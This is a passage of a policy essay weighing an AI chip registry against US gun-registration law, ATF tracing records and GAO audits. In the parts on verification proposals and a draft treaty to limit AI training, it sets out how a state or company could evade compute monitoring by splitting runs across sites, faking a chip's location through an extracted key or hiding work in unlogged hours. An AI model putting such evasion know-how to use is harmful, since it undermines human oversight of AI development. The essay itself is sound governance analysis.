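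He writes that the statute prohibits the existence of the system, whatever officials intended, but its text restrains rules and regulations, and ATF could run an AI model over its own files without issuing a rule. The spending bans seem a stronger barrier. The rider against electronic retrieval of closed dealers' records by name or personal identification code would apply to queries about individuals that draw on those records. It might not apply to a search that started from a county instead of a name and returned every buyer there, though the ban on centralizing dealers' records could still apply. On this analysis, existing law is weakest against searches that list a whole population.

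The test also seems too broad in covering reverse tracing. ATF already links a serial number to a first buyer, and Congress deliberately preserved that ability. If an AI model did the same search faster, for one gun in one criminal investigation, it is hard to see why the result would be a registry. Schlangen's objection is more convincing if officials could run such searches without a case to justify each one.

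For chips, his argument implies that a ban on lists might not achieve much. Officials could estimate a company's holdings from electricity records, building permits and customs declarations. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a site that draws 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. States are collecting more of this kind of information for unrelated reasons. In September 2026 California's governor signed seven bills on data centers, which according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* include measures on reporting and the disclosure of water use. To keep officials from knowing who held large numbers of chips, a law would have to stop them from drawing obvious conclusions from records they need to run the power grid.

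### The right to compute

The campaign for state "right to compute" laws is the closest thing to a gun-rights movement for computers. Montana Governor Greg Gianforte signed the first such law on April 16, 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes that the law's sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners, who also run large numbers of specialized computers.

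Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) begins with a finding that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use computing technology. If a government restriction on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes infringes those rights, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Lawyers call this kind of test strict scrutiny, and governments often fail it. The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that officials cannot achieve by less restrictive means, such as preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes or abating nuisances from data centers. Computational resources include hardware, software, networks and almost anything else that processes information, from home computers to clusters of AI chips.

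Supporters describe the laws as a way to put the burden of proof on the government. The advocacy group ALEC Action argued in a letter to New Hampshire legislators, *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, that officials should address illegal conduct and leave "the technological tool itself" alone. Gun-rights groups make the same distinction when they ask governments to punish criminals rather than regulate guns. *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, connects the right to compute with property, free expression and privacy. Another proposed model law, also called *The Right to Compute Act*, explicitly compares the right to compute with gun rights, presenting it as an extension of freedom of thought through technology, as the right to bear arms is an extension of self-defense.

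Most of the bills follow a template from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model laws for state legislators. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* shares nearly all of the Montana act's wording, but leaves out the requirement that anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure write a risk management policy. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that supports the laws, says Montana also requires a shutdown mechanism, but the enrolled act does not.

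Other states have been slower to act. In New Hampshire, a House committee endorsed a right-to-compute bill 15 to 0 and the full House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August. South Carolina legislators introduced a similar bill in January 2026.

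Montana's act and ALEC's model bill do not ban chip registries. Neither mentions registration, and both define "government actions" as measures that restrict the common or intended use of computing resources. An owner who had to send the state a list of serial numbers could still use the chips as before, so a reporting duty alone would probably not count as a government action. If the state forbade the use of unregistered chips, an owner would have a much better case that the rule restricted use. Officials would then have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as leaving the records with chip makers, would not be enough.

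Montana's act also binds only state and local bodies and states that it does not preempt federal law, so it would not affect a federal registry, including one that Congress created to carry out a treaty. The 1986 gun law, by contrast, named registration explicitly and restrained federal regulators. A later Montana legislature could repeal the act or write an exception into a new law. Some New Hampshire legislators have proposed putting the right in the state constitution, which would be harder to undo.

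### The argument for chips, step by step

Opponents of a chip list can start from the same premise as the right-to-compute laws, that owning computers is lawful and the government should have to justify any duty it imposes on people who have broken no law. The best reply is that the duty would fall mainly on companies that already report to tax, securities and environmental agencies, and that a data center has a much weaker claim to privacy than a gun owner's home. The cases on membership lists apply better to customers who rent computing time, because a list of who trains which models could expose the work of a political group or a journalist. A list of who owns the buildings and chips would reveal much less.

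Another objection is that a list would include only the owners who obey it. Johnston says this about guns, and a smuggler of AI chips would be no more likely to register than a gun trafficker. But a chip registry is mainly meant to get large, lawful companies to comply, since they own most of the clusters that could carry out prohibited training. Only a few suppliers make the chips, so a government could record new ones at the factory instead of relying on buyers to report them. It would still miss chips that owners bought before the rule and didn't declare, and there could be enough of these to matter if the limit on training were low.

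The cost of a registry is harder to predict. Canada's experience with its gun registry suggests that governments underestimate it. Industry groups objected to California's data center bills partly because, they said, the burdens would drive investment to other states. A chip registry may cost less to run than Canada's, because AI companies buy chips in bulk and keep inventories of them, while Canada had to deal with millions of individual owners, many of whom bought one gun at a time. But it would become expensive if owners had to report every failed chip and every move between buildings.

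A list could also expose secrets. An AI company's chip purchases indicate how large a model it can train, which competitors would like to know. The right-to-compute acts leave trade secret law unchanged, and federal law lets agencies withhold confidential business information from public records requests, but those protections do not help if someone steals the list. A single AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a file of owners and addresses would interest thieves, smugglers and foreign intelligence services. Many large data centers are already easy to find, so the added risk would fall mostly on smaller owners. A government could reduce the risk by storing serial numbers and addresses separately, though inspectors would need both.

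Chip makers have objected most strongly to controls built into the hardware. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 company post that "kill switches" and secret means of access would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption hardware to which the government would have held a key. His argument applies only partly to location verification. A chip that answers a timed signal reveals roughly where it is without giving anyone the power to shut it down, but the function would still add software that an attacker could target. A registry kept on paper or in a database requires no change to the chip.

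Opponents can also argue that officials will find new uses for the list. New York's registry and the 1994 shotgun notices support this argument. The usual reply is that Congress can restrict the uses in advance, as it did when it barred officials from using background checks to register gun owners. But such restrictions can be lost in legislative bargaining, as were the safeguards that senators proposed in 1984 for closed dealers' records. Opponents of chip lists could reasonably insist that the law creating the list also limit its uses and set a deadline for deletion.

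The most serious objection is that a list of AI chips would make seizing them possible. Gun-control advocates often deny that they want to confiscate guns, so their opponents have to argue about hidden or future intentions. Opponents of a chip list can point to an actual proposal, a treaty that would have governments move AI chips into monitored sites. Supporters of such a treaty can reply that they state this purpose openly, that a legislature could reject it, and that officials do not need a registry to find a 140-megawatt data center.

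That last reply holds only for the largest owners. A university or small company with a few dozen chips draws too little power to stand out, and a registry might be the only way for officials to find it. A lower registration threshold would make a chip registry more like a gun registry and strengthen the confiscation argument.

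## The case that AI chips can and should be registered

Supporters of a chip registry argue that it would help enforce a limit on AI training. Two governments that agree on such a limit each need to know about the other's chips as well as their own, because either could gain by cheating.

Supporters want a chip registry for different reasons. Some mainly want officials to see how AI is developing. Others believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and want governments to stop anyone from building it until researchers can make it safe. They ask for much lower thresholds and stricter checks.

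### The registry as one option among several

In the best-known early version of this proposal, published in February 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed an international AI chip registry as one of four ways for governments to track and assess how people develop and use advanced AI. The other three were estimating companies' capabilities from public information about their chips, requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report how much computing they use for training, and monitoring what runs on the chips with methods that protect private data.

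A developer that rents all its computing power would appear in the training reports but not in the registry, so an official looking for prohibited training would want both records.

Sastry and colleagues offer the registry as an illustration, so a legislature that wanted one would have to choose the threshold and the penalty. They suggest that any such system exclude small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI, include privacy protections, and use chip-based controls only against risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. They also suggest legal safeguards and periodic reviews of which technologies the rules cover. Opponents of registries ask for much the same limits but doubt that they last.

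### Declarations that inspectors can check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how governments such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They assume that leaders want the agreement to work and that any cheater has a state's money and engineers.

Each side would first declare its AI chips, and international inspectors would visit the data centers to count them. Monitors at the factories could record new chips as they were made. Officials would then have to ensure that no declared chip disappeared. Inspectors could install security cameras to watch for chips leaving a building. Alternatively, chips could answer timed signals from servers around the world and prove their identity with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could fake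 a chip's location, so Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs better chip security first. Inspections could begin immediately but, unlike timed signals, would require governments to let inspectors in.

To detect undeclared chips, officials would need production figures as well as owners' declarations. If factories had shipped one million chips and owners had declared 950,000, officials would know that 50,000 were missing, though not where they were. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centers, which may be hard to detect. Operators can also increasingly spread one training run across several linked sites, so a search for one enormous building could miss the run.

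An accurate count of chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data center logs its chips' work and shows that too few hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden run. Checkers could rerun part of the logged work in a data center that both sides trust. The unexplained share would have to be small. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per chip per second, one percent of those hours is enough for about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about 0.3 percent of a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but about a quarter of a limit of 10²⁴.

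Inspectors could also restrict the network connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little data, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run, in which chips constantly exchange much more data.

Physical inspection is the only major part of this plan that is ready for use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-resistant add-on, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they say the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research. They discuss how to detect violations but not how to enforce the rules, so they propose no penalty for a false declaration.

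### A draft treaty with a threshold of 16 chips

A year later, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argues that governments impose strict rules on far smaller risks in the nuclear industry and elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think AI developers are not on track to solve the problem of controlling such systems in time. Someone who thinks the true risk is a tiny fraction of 10 percent has little reason to accept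 the treaty's rules.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers have already passed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computing.

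The limit on chips is also low. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility. The number has to be small because, by a rough calculation, 16 chips each running 10¹⁵ operations per second and sharing the work perfectly would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Ten thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in a little over a day. With the training limit this low, inspectors who visited a large data center once a month could miss a whole prohibited run. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access at first, and later replace some of it with tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips.

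Owners would have to report their chips, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies in the coalition's member countries would check the reports against supply-chain records, electricity use, published information and tips from whistleblowers. They could also carry out challenge inspections, in which one side demands access to a site it suspects. A false report would have to agree with all of this evidence to go undetected. A US-Chinese executive council, which could admit other members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks.

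The enforcement measures include export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of a project to build superintelligence. Most of these are tools for one government to use against another. A company that hid chips from its own government would presumably also face criminal penalties there, as an American who hides an unregistered machine gun does now.

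Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would delay useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Inspections could also leak secrets. They say the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and include a plan for introducing it in stages. A registry could be one of the early stages. But anyone who registered chips under this plan would know that the final stage required moving all but the smallest holdings into monitored sites.

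### How chips differ from guns

A small number of firms dominate several steps in the AI chip supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, according to Sastry and colleagues. Production is also slow to expand, so a new supplier could not easily emerge to serve buyers who wanted to avoid registration. Guns, by contrast, have many makers, and a person with modest skill and tools can build one at home.

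Registration at the factory would miss the chips already in use, and it could become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and production bottlenecks are to ease. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls could encourage buyers to divert chips and countries to build independent supply chains. If a country made its own chips and stayed outside the agreement, the registry would not include them.

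Supporters also argue that large clusters, unlike rifles, are hard to hide because thousands of chips in one place need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

Supporters' own work weakens this argument. Scher and Thiergart expect that if governments banned large training runs, cheats would secretly spread a run over many sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips or fewer at each. Sixteen chips use only about 22 kilowatts, so a threshold that low would have to depend on sales and factory records.

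Another difference is that companies own most large clusters. If governments excluded small holdings, as Sastry and colleagues recommend, a chip registry would resemble an industrial permit system more than gun registration. The 2025 draft would lose much of this advantage because its threshold would also cover university laboratories and small firms.

Finally, the Second Amendment protects the right to "keep and bear Arms", but the Constitution doesn't mention computers. Chip owners would have to rely on general protections, such as those for speech and property, or on state laws like Montana's. This helps supporters of a chip registry, but less than it seems, because the Constitution also limits which subjects Congress may regulate. In August 2026, a federal court used those limits, not the Second Amendment, to block part of the oldest gun registry in the country.

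### The registry Congress created in 1934

The National Firearms Act registry, which the 1986 ban left in place, gives supporters of chip registration an American precedent. It covers machine guns, silencers, rifles with barrels under 16 inches, shotguns with barrels under 18 inches, destructive devices such as grenades, and "any other weapons", a category that includes pen guns and cane guns (Federal Register, 2026).

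*Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, an August 5, 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, describes the registration procedure. An owner who wants to sell a registered weapon sends ATF an application listing its maker, caliber, barrel length and serial number. The buyer provides fingerprints, a photograph, a date of birth and a home address, and sends a copy of the application to the chief local law enforcement officer, who can tell ATF of any reason to refuse. The buyer cannot take possession until ATF approves, which can take weeks. A person who wants to make such a weapon files a similar application and engraves a serial number on the weapon. The registry then lists the weapon with the name and address of the person entitled to have it.

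Anyone who possesses an unregistered weapon of this kind risks the same prison term, fine and seizure that owners of the reclassified shotguns faced in 1994. A conviction can also bring a lifetime ban on owning guns.

A chip law modeled on the 1934 act would be stricter than most registry proposals. The government would have to approve each buyer before delivery, whereas proposals usually have sellers or owners report a transfer they have already agreed on. The law would also apply to a single chip, since the 1934 act has no minimum quantity.

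The machine gun registry also gives some reason to doubt that lists lead to confiscation. When Congress banned civilians from buying new machine guns in 1986, it let people keep the ones they had already registered, even though officials had a list of the owners. Registration became these owners' proof that their guns were legal.

But Congress chose weapons that it wanted to make rare. Until 2026 a buyer or maker paid a $200 tax on nearly every listed weapon, and the court estimates that $200 in 1934 was worth roughly $5,000 in today's money. The registry did not cover handguns and ordinary rifles, which millions of Americans owned. Governments want AI chips to be plentiful for most purposes, and companies buy them in large numbers. The precedent suggests that Americans will accept a registry of unusual and dangerous goods, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept a registry of goods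 that a whole industry uses every day.

### Haynes v. United States and the duty to confess

The 1934 registry nearly collapsed in 1968 because of the Fifth Amendment, which says that the government cannot compel people to be witnesses against themselves in criminal cases. Federal prosecutors had charged Miles Haynes with possessing an unregistered short-barreled shotgun. The law at the time did not require people who had obtained a listed weapon through the proper procedure to register it again, so the duty to register fell mainly on people who had obtained their weapons illegally.

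Haynes argued that he could have obeyed the registration requirement only by telling the government that he had broken the law. In *Haynes v. United States*, the Supreme Court agreed, holding that a proper claim of the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defense to a charge of failing to register a weapon or possessing an unregistered one. The government had suggested saving the law by restricting how prosecutors used information from registrations, but the Court left any such change to Congress.

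Congress rewrote the act later that year, moving the duty to register from the person who held a weapon to the people who made, imported or transferred it. It also barred prosecutors from using registration information against the person who supplied it for crimes committed before or at the time of filing, though they could still prosecute anyone who supplied false information. A 30-day amnesty in late 1968 let people register weapons they already had. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades, the Supreme Court upheld the revised registry.

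The same problem could arise with chips, because an order to declare all existing chips would require smugglers to incriminate themselves. In the United States the problem would be limited, because companies would make most of the declarations and corporations cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. But an individual with a few dozen smuggled chips could claim it. Drafters could follow Congress's fix by requiring makers and sellers to register new chips, and by offering holders of old ones an amnesty and a promise that prosecutors would not use their declarations against them. That promise would matter most if the reporting threshold were low, since individuals and informal groups would then have to report.

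### The tax that fell to zero

Congress based the 1934 act on its power to tax, and registration helped the government collect the $200 tax. The Supreme Court accepted the act as a tax in 1937.

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a large tax and spending law that cut the tax on making or transferring silencers, short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns and "any other weapons" to zero from January 1, 2026. The tax on machine guns and destructive devices stayed at $200. The law's sponsors had also wanted to remove the newly untaxed items from the 1934 act altogether, but according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Florida AG Slashes Red Tape On Rifles, Shotguns*, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what the chamber's budget rules allow, struck out that language. The registration requirement therefore still applies to them.

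A group of gun owners, companies and associations, including Gun Owners of America, sued on the day Trump signed the law, and 15 states eventually joined. Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for the plaintiffs on August 5, 2026, holding that registration could no longer serve to collect a tax that did not exist. The government argued that Congress could instead require registration under its power to regulate interstate commerce, but Hendrix answered that Congress had never used that power in this part of the act. He did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that registration violated the Second Amendment.

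His reasoning is open to challenge, because the Supreme Court said in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948) that a law's validity does not depend on which power Congress says it is using. But no appeals court will review his ruling, because the government decided not to appeal. On August 11, lawmakers urged the Justice Department to let the decision stand, in a letter published by Senator Daines's office (2026). The department also let the deadline for seeking a delay pass, according to *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock 2026), published by an outlet of the gun-control group Everytown.

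The injunction protected only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers. On October 9, 2026, ATF went further and announced that it would no longer require anyone in the country to register the four untaxed kinds of weapon or get approval before making or transferring them. The National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* explains that ATF presented this as enforcement discretion, which it could reverse. The statute still treats unregistered items as contraband. Dealers must still run background checks and keep Forms 4473, and state laws still apply. Maryland's police say that owners there must still register, while Florida's attorney general says that his state will not prosecute people for having unregistered short-barreled guns.

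Supporters of the registry object to the change on safety grounds. In a September letter opposing a separate ATF proposal, a group of states called the act a public safety measure that restricts particularly dangerous weapons (California Attorney General, 2026). In *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”*, Lickenbrock (2026) predicts that more people will make untraceable silencers and short-barreled guns at home. It is too early for evidence on whether they will.

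Other lawsuits continue. The Second Amendment Foundation's *Motion Filed in Third SAF-Supported National Firearms Act Lawsuit* (2026) describes *Roberts v. ATF*, one of three challenges the group supports, in which the plaintiffs asked for judgment in April. Another court could uphold registration, but a ruling against the government would change little while ATF is not enforcing the rule. The registry of machine guns and destructive devices remains in force.

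The pause could damage the registry even if ATF resumes enforcement. People who made or bought silencers without registering them would be missing from the list, and they could not add themselves later because Congress changed the law after *Haynes* to require registration when an item is made or transferred. According to the National Law Review, ATF also lets owners remove items from the registry by email, and owners who changed their minds would have to wait for the attorney general to declare an amnesty.

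Congress could give a chip registry a firmer legal basis than the 1934 act had. Most AI chips cross a national border before an American company installs them, and almost all cross state lines. Congress could therefore base the law explicitly on its power to regulate foreign and interstate commerce, as the Gun Control Act does for gun dealers. The registry would then not depend on a tax that a later Congress could cut to zero, though each administration would still have to be willing to enforce the law.

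## Whether sellers' records can replace a central list

A federal registry of AI chips would need a new law and a series of administrations willing to enforce it. The way the country handles ordinary guns suggests a compromise in which chip makers and resellers would keep records of their own sales, and an official with a good reason could ask who bought a particular chip. No government office would hold a list of owners, so a thief or a later administration would have no single file to take.

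Gun tracing shows that police can answer a great many questions using sellers' records, but also that the arrangement needs a lot of upkeep. Police need some way to search the billions of pages of sales records, but unrestricted searching would turn them into a registry, so Congress, auditors and courts have argued for decades about how much searching to allow. Chips add another difficulty, because police who request a trace already have the gun, whereas officials looking for prohibited training would be looking for chips that nobody has reported.

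### An archive that staff read page by page

ATF reports in its May 2026 proposal on record retention that its tracing center ran 614,995 traces in fiscal year 2024 and identified a buyer in 464,325 of them. For 414,405 of the successful traces, or 89 percent, staff needed only records less than 20 years old. Many guns reach the police fairly soon after a shop sells them. Half of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021 were recovered within 1,293 days, or about three and a half years, of their last known sale.

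Sellers hold only some of the records behind these traces. Dealers that close must send theirs to ATF, which had about 1.3 billion images of them in June 2025, up from about 297 million in May 2016. ATF was receiving another 6.8 million records each month. Its staff used this archive in 46 percent of traces in 2023, according to ATF figures in *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026), a letter opposing ATF's proposal from the gun-control group Everytown. They also used it to trace the rifle from the 2024 attack in Butler.

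The images show buyers' names and addresses beside the guns they bought. ATF keeps them from working as a list of owners by making them hard to search. As GAO described the process in 2016, staff sort a closed dealer's paper records by date, scan them as images, and tag each batch with the dealer's license number and the earliest sale date. They don't run text-recognition software, so a computer can't search the words on the page. If a dealer sends searchable files on a hard drive, ATF converts those into plain images too.

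To complete a trace, an analyst calls up the dealer's batches, narrows them down by date, and reads through the pages, sometimes thousands of them, until the serial number appears. In 2016 only about 1 percent of the records had an index entry for the gun's serial number.

ATF works this way because spending bans stop it from centralizing dealers' records and from searching closed dealers' records by name. Owners' privacy depends partly on those laws and partly on the labor of searching, since nobody would read more than a billion images by hand to find one person's guns. Schlangen argues, in effect, that AI models that can read scanned forms may soon make such a search possible with very little labor.

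### What auditors found in 1996 and 2016

Members of Congress have twice asked GAO to check whether ATF obeys the restrictions. GAO's *Federal Firearms Licensee Data* (1996) examined ATF's position that the ban on centralizing records only stopped it from imposing new reporting duties on dealers, and that it could arrange the records it already had as it liked. GAO disagreed because the ban's wording is not limited to rules or reporting duties. But it also rejected the view that the ban outlawed every central file, because ATF could not do its job without gathering some records. GAO asked whether ATF was gathering records to carry out a specific duty, and whether it was combining sales data in ways that went beyond the purposes of the Gun Control Act.

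The two systems GAO examined passed this test. One held records from dealers that had closed, which were then on microfilm, with a computer index of serial numbers and dealers' license numbers but no buyers' names. GAO noted that the bill the Senate passed in 1985 would have barred ATF from keeping these records in a central place or entering them into a computer, and that Congress dropped the provision from the final law. ATF accepted GAO's broader reading of the spending ban. Its inspectors then reviewed other databases and reported in early 1997 that those also complied, according to GAO's follow-up notes on the report.

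Twenty years later GAO counted 25 ATF data systems related to firearms, 16 of which contained information on retail buyers. It examined four that staff use in tracing and found that the scanned archive complied with the law. Access 2000, a program much like today's NTC Connect, also complied as long as each firm's sales data stayed on a server at the firm's own premises. In fiscal year 2015 analysts completed about 131,000 traces using Access 2000, nearly as many as with the scanned archive.

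GAO concluded, however, that part of Access 2000 violated the spending ban. Eight participating firms went out of business between 2000 and 2012, and ATF put their data on a single server at the tracing center. The data had been lawful while each firm kept it on its own premises, and the law already required closed firms' records to go to the archive of unsearchable images. ATF deleted the data from the server in March 2016. It also deleted information that a regional program had added to its database of suspected crime guns between 2007 and 2009, which GAO found to violate the same ban.

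The audits also give some evidence on whether an agency deletes records when it says it will. ATF's policy is to remove buyers' names from its database of multiple handgun sales after two years unless the gun has been involved in a trace. In 1996 GAO found 2,291 records past that deadline, though a few may have belonged there, and ATF said it would purge the database weekly. In 2016 GAO found that ATF had kept more than 10,000 names in the database too long. Even after deleting a name, ATF keeps a scan of the original report indefinitely, which only tracing center staff can consult.

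GAO found two of the four systems in full compliance, and ATF corrected the violations during the audit. But Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had helped request the audit, wrote that the report revealed "numerous instances" of noncompliance. The audits found no sign that ATF had compiled a general list of gun owners, but they did find that officials had let data accumulate where the law did not allow it. On the closed firms' server, this went on for more than 15 years before outsiders noticed.

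If officials searched chip makers' ledgers remotely, as ATF searched gun makers' ledgers, a chip law would need to specify what happens to the ledger of a maker or reseller that goes bankrupt. It would also need to give an outside auditor access to the officials' systems.

### Background checks and *NRA v. Reno*

The FBI's background checks raised a different question, whether a list the government promises to delete is a registry while it exists. For each check, the dealer sends the FBI or a state agency the buyer's name, sex, race, date of birth and state of residence. A Justice Department rule that took effect in 1998 let the FBI keep this information on approved buyers for up to six months in an "audit log". The department had proposed 18 months. It wanted the log to catch dealers who ran checks on people who weren't buying guns, such as neighbors they were curious about, and examiners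 who approved buyers they should have refused.

The National Rifle Association sued on the day the rule took effect and lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit (*National Rifle Ass'n of America, Inc. v. Reno*, 2000). The Brady Act says that when a buyer passes, the system must "destroy all records" of the check except an identification number and the date it was assigned. The NRA argued that the records had to be destroyed at once. Judge David Tatel, writing for the majority, pointed out that the House had passed a version with the word "immediately," which the final act left out.

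Tatel then considered whether the log was a "system for the registration" of guns, gun owners or sales, which the act forbids. The log covered only six months and did not include buyers' addresses, which guns they wanted, or whether approved buyers completed their purchases. The government contrasted it with the machine gun registry, which is permanent and far more detailed. Tatel accepted the contrast but did not rule out that someone could turn the log into a registry.

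Judge David Sentelle dissented, arguing that Congress had ordered the records destroyed immediately. Kopel, Gallant and Eisen, of the libertarian Independence Institute, objected that partial or temporary registration is still a "system of registration". Their argument has some force, since the law has no exception for small or short-lived systems. But by that reasoning the FBI could not keep a buyer's name even for the three business days it may take to resolve an uncertain check, and the NRA's own lawyer conceded that it could.

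The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects NRA Challenge to Brady Law's Retention*, a statement by the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group. By then the Justice Department, under a new attorney general, John Ashcroft, had suspended an updated version of the rule, citing privacy. In July 2001 the department proposed changing how long the FBI kept information on approved buyers. It received 1,164 comments before issuing a final rule in 2004, according to the Federal Register. Congress settled the question with the 24-hour destruction rule it first adopted for fiscal year 2004.

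The records the FBI may keep are still useful. ATF describes how an inspector can compare the audit log with a dealer's files and find a check that the dealer requested but has no form for. The inspector doesn't need the buyer's name to do this. A similar arrangement might suit chips. An outside body could hold only serial numbers and dates of sale, and officials could check sellers' ledgers against them. This would reveal sales missing from a ledger, but it would not show who owned the chips.

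### Twenty years, thirty years or indefinitely

A system that relies on sellers' records needs a rule for how long sellers must keep them. ATF's first rules under the Gun Control Act made dealers keep records permanently. In 1985 it adopted the 20-year period because it seldom needed older records. According to Everytown, ATF returned to indefinite retention in 2022 for three reasons: scanning had made storage cheaper, guns last for decades, and 16,324 traces had failed between 2010 and 2021 because a dealer had thrown the records away. Of those traces, 1,013 involved a homicide or attempted homicide.

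In May 2026 ATF used the same kind of failure to argue the opposite, that dealers should not have to keep records as long. It had closed 1,349 traces for this reason in fiscal year 2021, only 0.26 percent of the total. ATF also cited a fall in the share of successful traces that needed records more than 20 years old, from about 27 percent in fiscal year 2014 to 11 percent in 2024. It asked the public whether dealers should have to keep records for 20 or 30 years. It expects the change to save dealers money but does not estimate how much.

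The proposal would also require ATF to destroy records from closed dealers 20 or 30 years after receiving them, instead of keeping them indefinitely as it does now. ATF says a limit would ease concerns that it has created a registry or will create one.

This second change matters more for tracing. ATF calculates that 49,920 of its successful traces in fiscal year 2024 used records more than 20 years old and would have failed without them. By its count, 48,319 of these traces used closed dealers' records from its archive. Few active dealers still had forms that old, because they could throw them away until 2022. Letting them do so again would make few traces fail at first, while emptying the archive could make tens of thousands fail each year.

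ATF also misstates the benefit of keeping records longer. It says that keeping them for 30 years instead of 20 would save almost 10,000 traces a year. But its own table shows that a 30-year limit would lose 29,377 traces and a 20-year limit 49,920, a difference of 20,543. The figure of almost 10,000 is the gain from extending the limit from 25 years to 30.

However, the estimate of 49,920 may overstate the immediate loss, because ATF would count the 20 years from the day it received a record. If a form from a 1995 sale reached the archive in 2010, ATF would keep it until 2030 under the shorter limit. The archive also might not shrink for long. At 6.8 million records a month, ATF would receive about 1.6 billion in 20 years, more than it holds now if each record makes about one image.

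Everytown argues that ATF understates the harm. It estimates that more than 67,000 of the guns police submit for tracing each year have first-sale records over 20 years old. To get this figure, it applied the share of such guns among traced guns, 12.9 percent, to all the guns submitted. The estimate is probably too high, because ATF can calculate the time since a gun's sale only when a trace succeeds, and many traces fail.

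Its argument about trends is stronger. Old records account for a smaller share of the traces that go through the archive, 21 percent in 2024 against 39 percent in 2011, but the number of traces using old records rose from 41,652 to 48,319. Americans also bought an unusual number of guns in 2020 and 2021, which for a time made crime guns look newer. Police will still recover some of those guns when they are old. Everytown adds that a federal archives schedule lets ATF destroy the images only when they are 50 years old or the agency no longer needs them, whichever is later, so ATF would have to get a new schedule approved before it could destroy them sooner.

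Gun Owners of America wants the government to keep far fewer sales records. *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026), an opinion piece on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, reports that the group calls the proposal a "step in the right direction" but inadequate, because it believes ATF's long-term storage of sales records already works as a national registry. The article itself suggests that after 10 years much of many people's collections would drop out of the records, whereas a 30-year period would cover many buyers for the rest of their lives. Everytown, arguing for keeping the records, quotes ATF director Robert Cekada, who told senators that they are "not organized as a comprehensive registry of firearms or firearm owners".

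ATF's *Modernize* page, last updated on November 16, 2026, still lists the rule as a proposal, though comments closed on August 4. Sellers of AI chips probably wouldn't need to keep records as long as gun dealers do, since companies replace computing hardware far sooner than people replace guns.

### Searching without a serial number

Police can trace a gun through dealers' records only after they have found it, so tracing cannot uncover a stockpile they don't know about.

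By contrast, officials enforcing a limit on AI training would have no serial number to ask about, because a company that wanted to train a prohibited model in secret would never let them see its chips. They would need to find out whether any large group of undeclared chips exists. To do that, they would have to compare what makers have sold with what owners declare, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

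GAO estimated that there were 350 million firearms in the United States in 2013 by adding up production and imports since 1899 and subtracting exports. It did not subtract guns that had been lost, broken or destroyed, so if a tenth were gone, the estimate would be too high by 35 million. Even an exact total would not have shown where the guns were, because the country has no general list of gun owners to compare it with.

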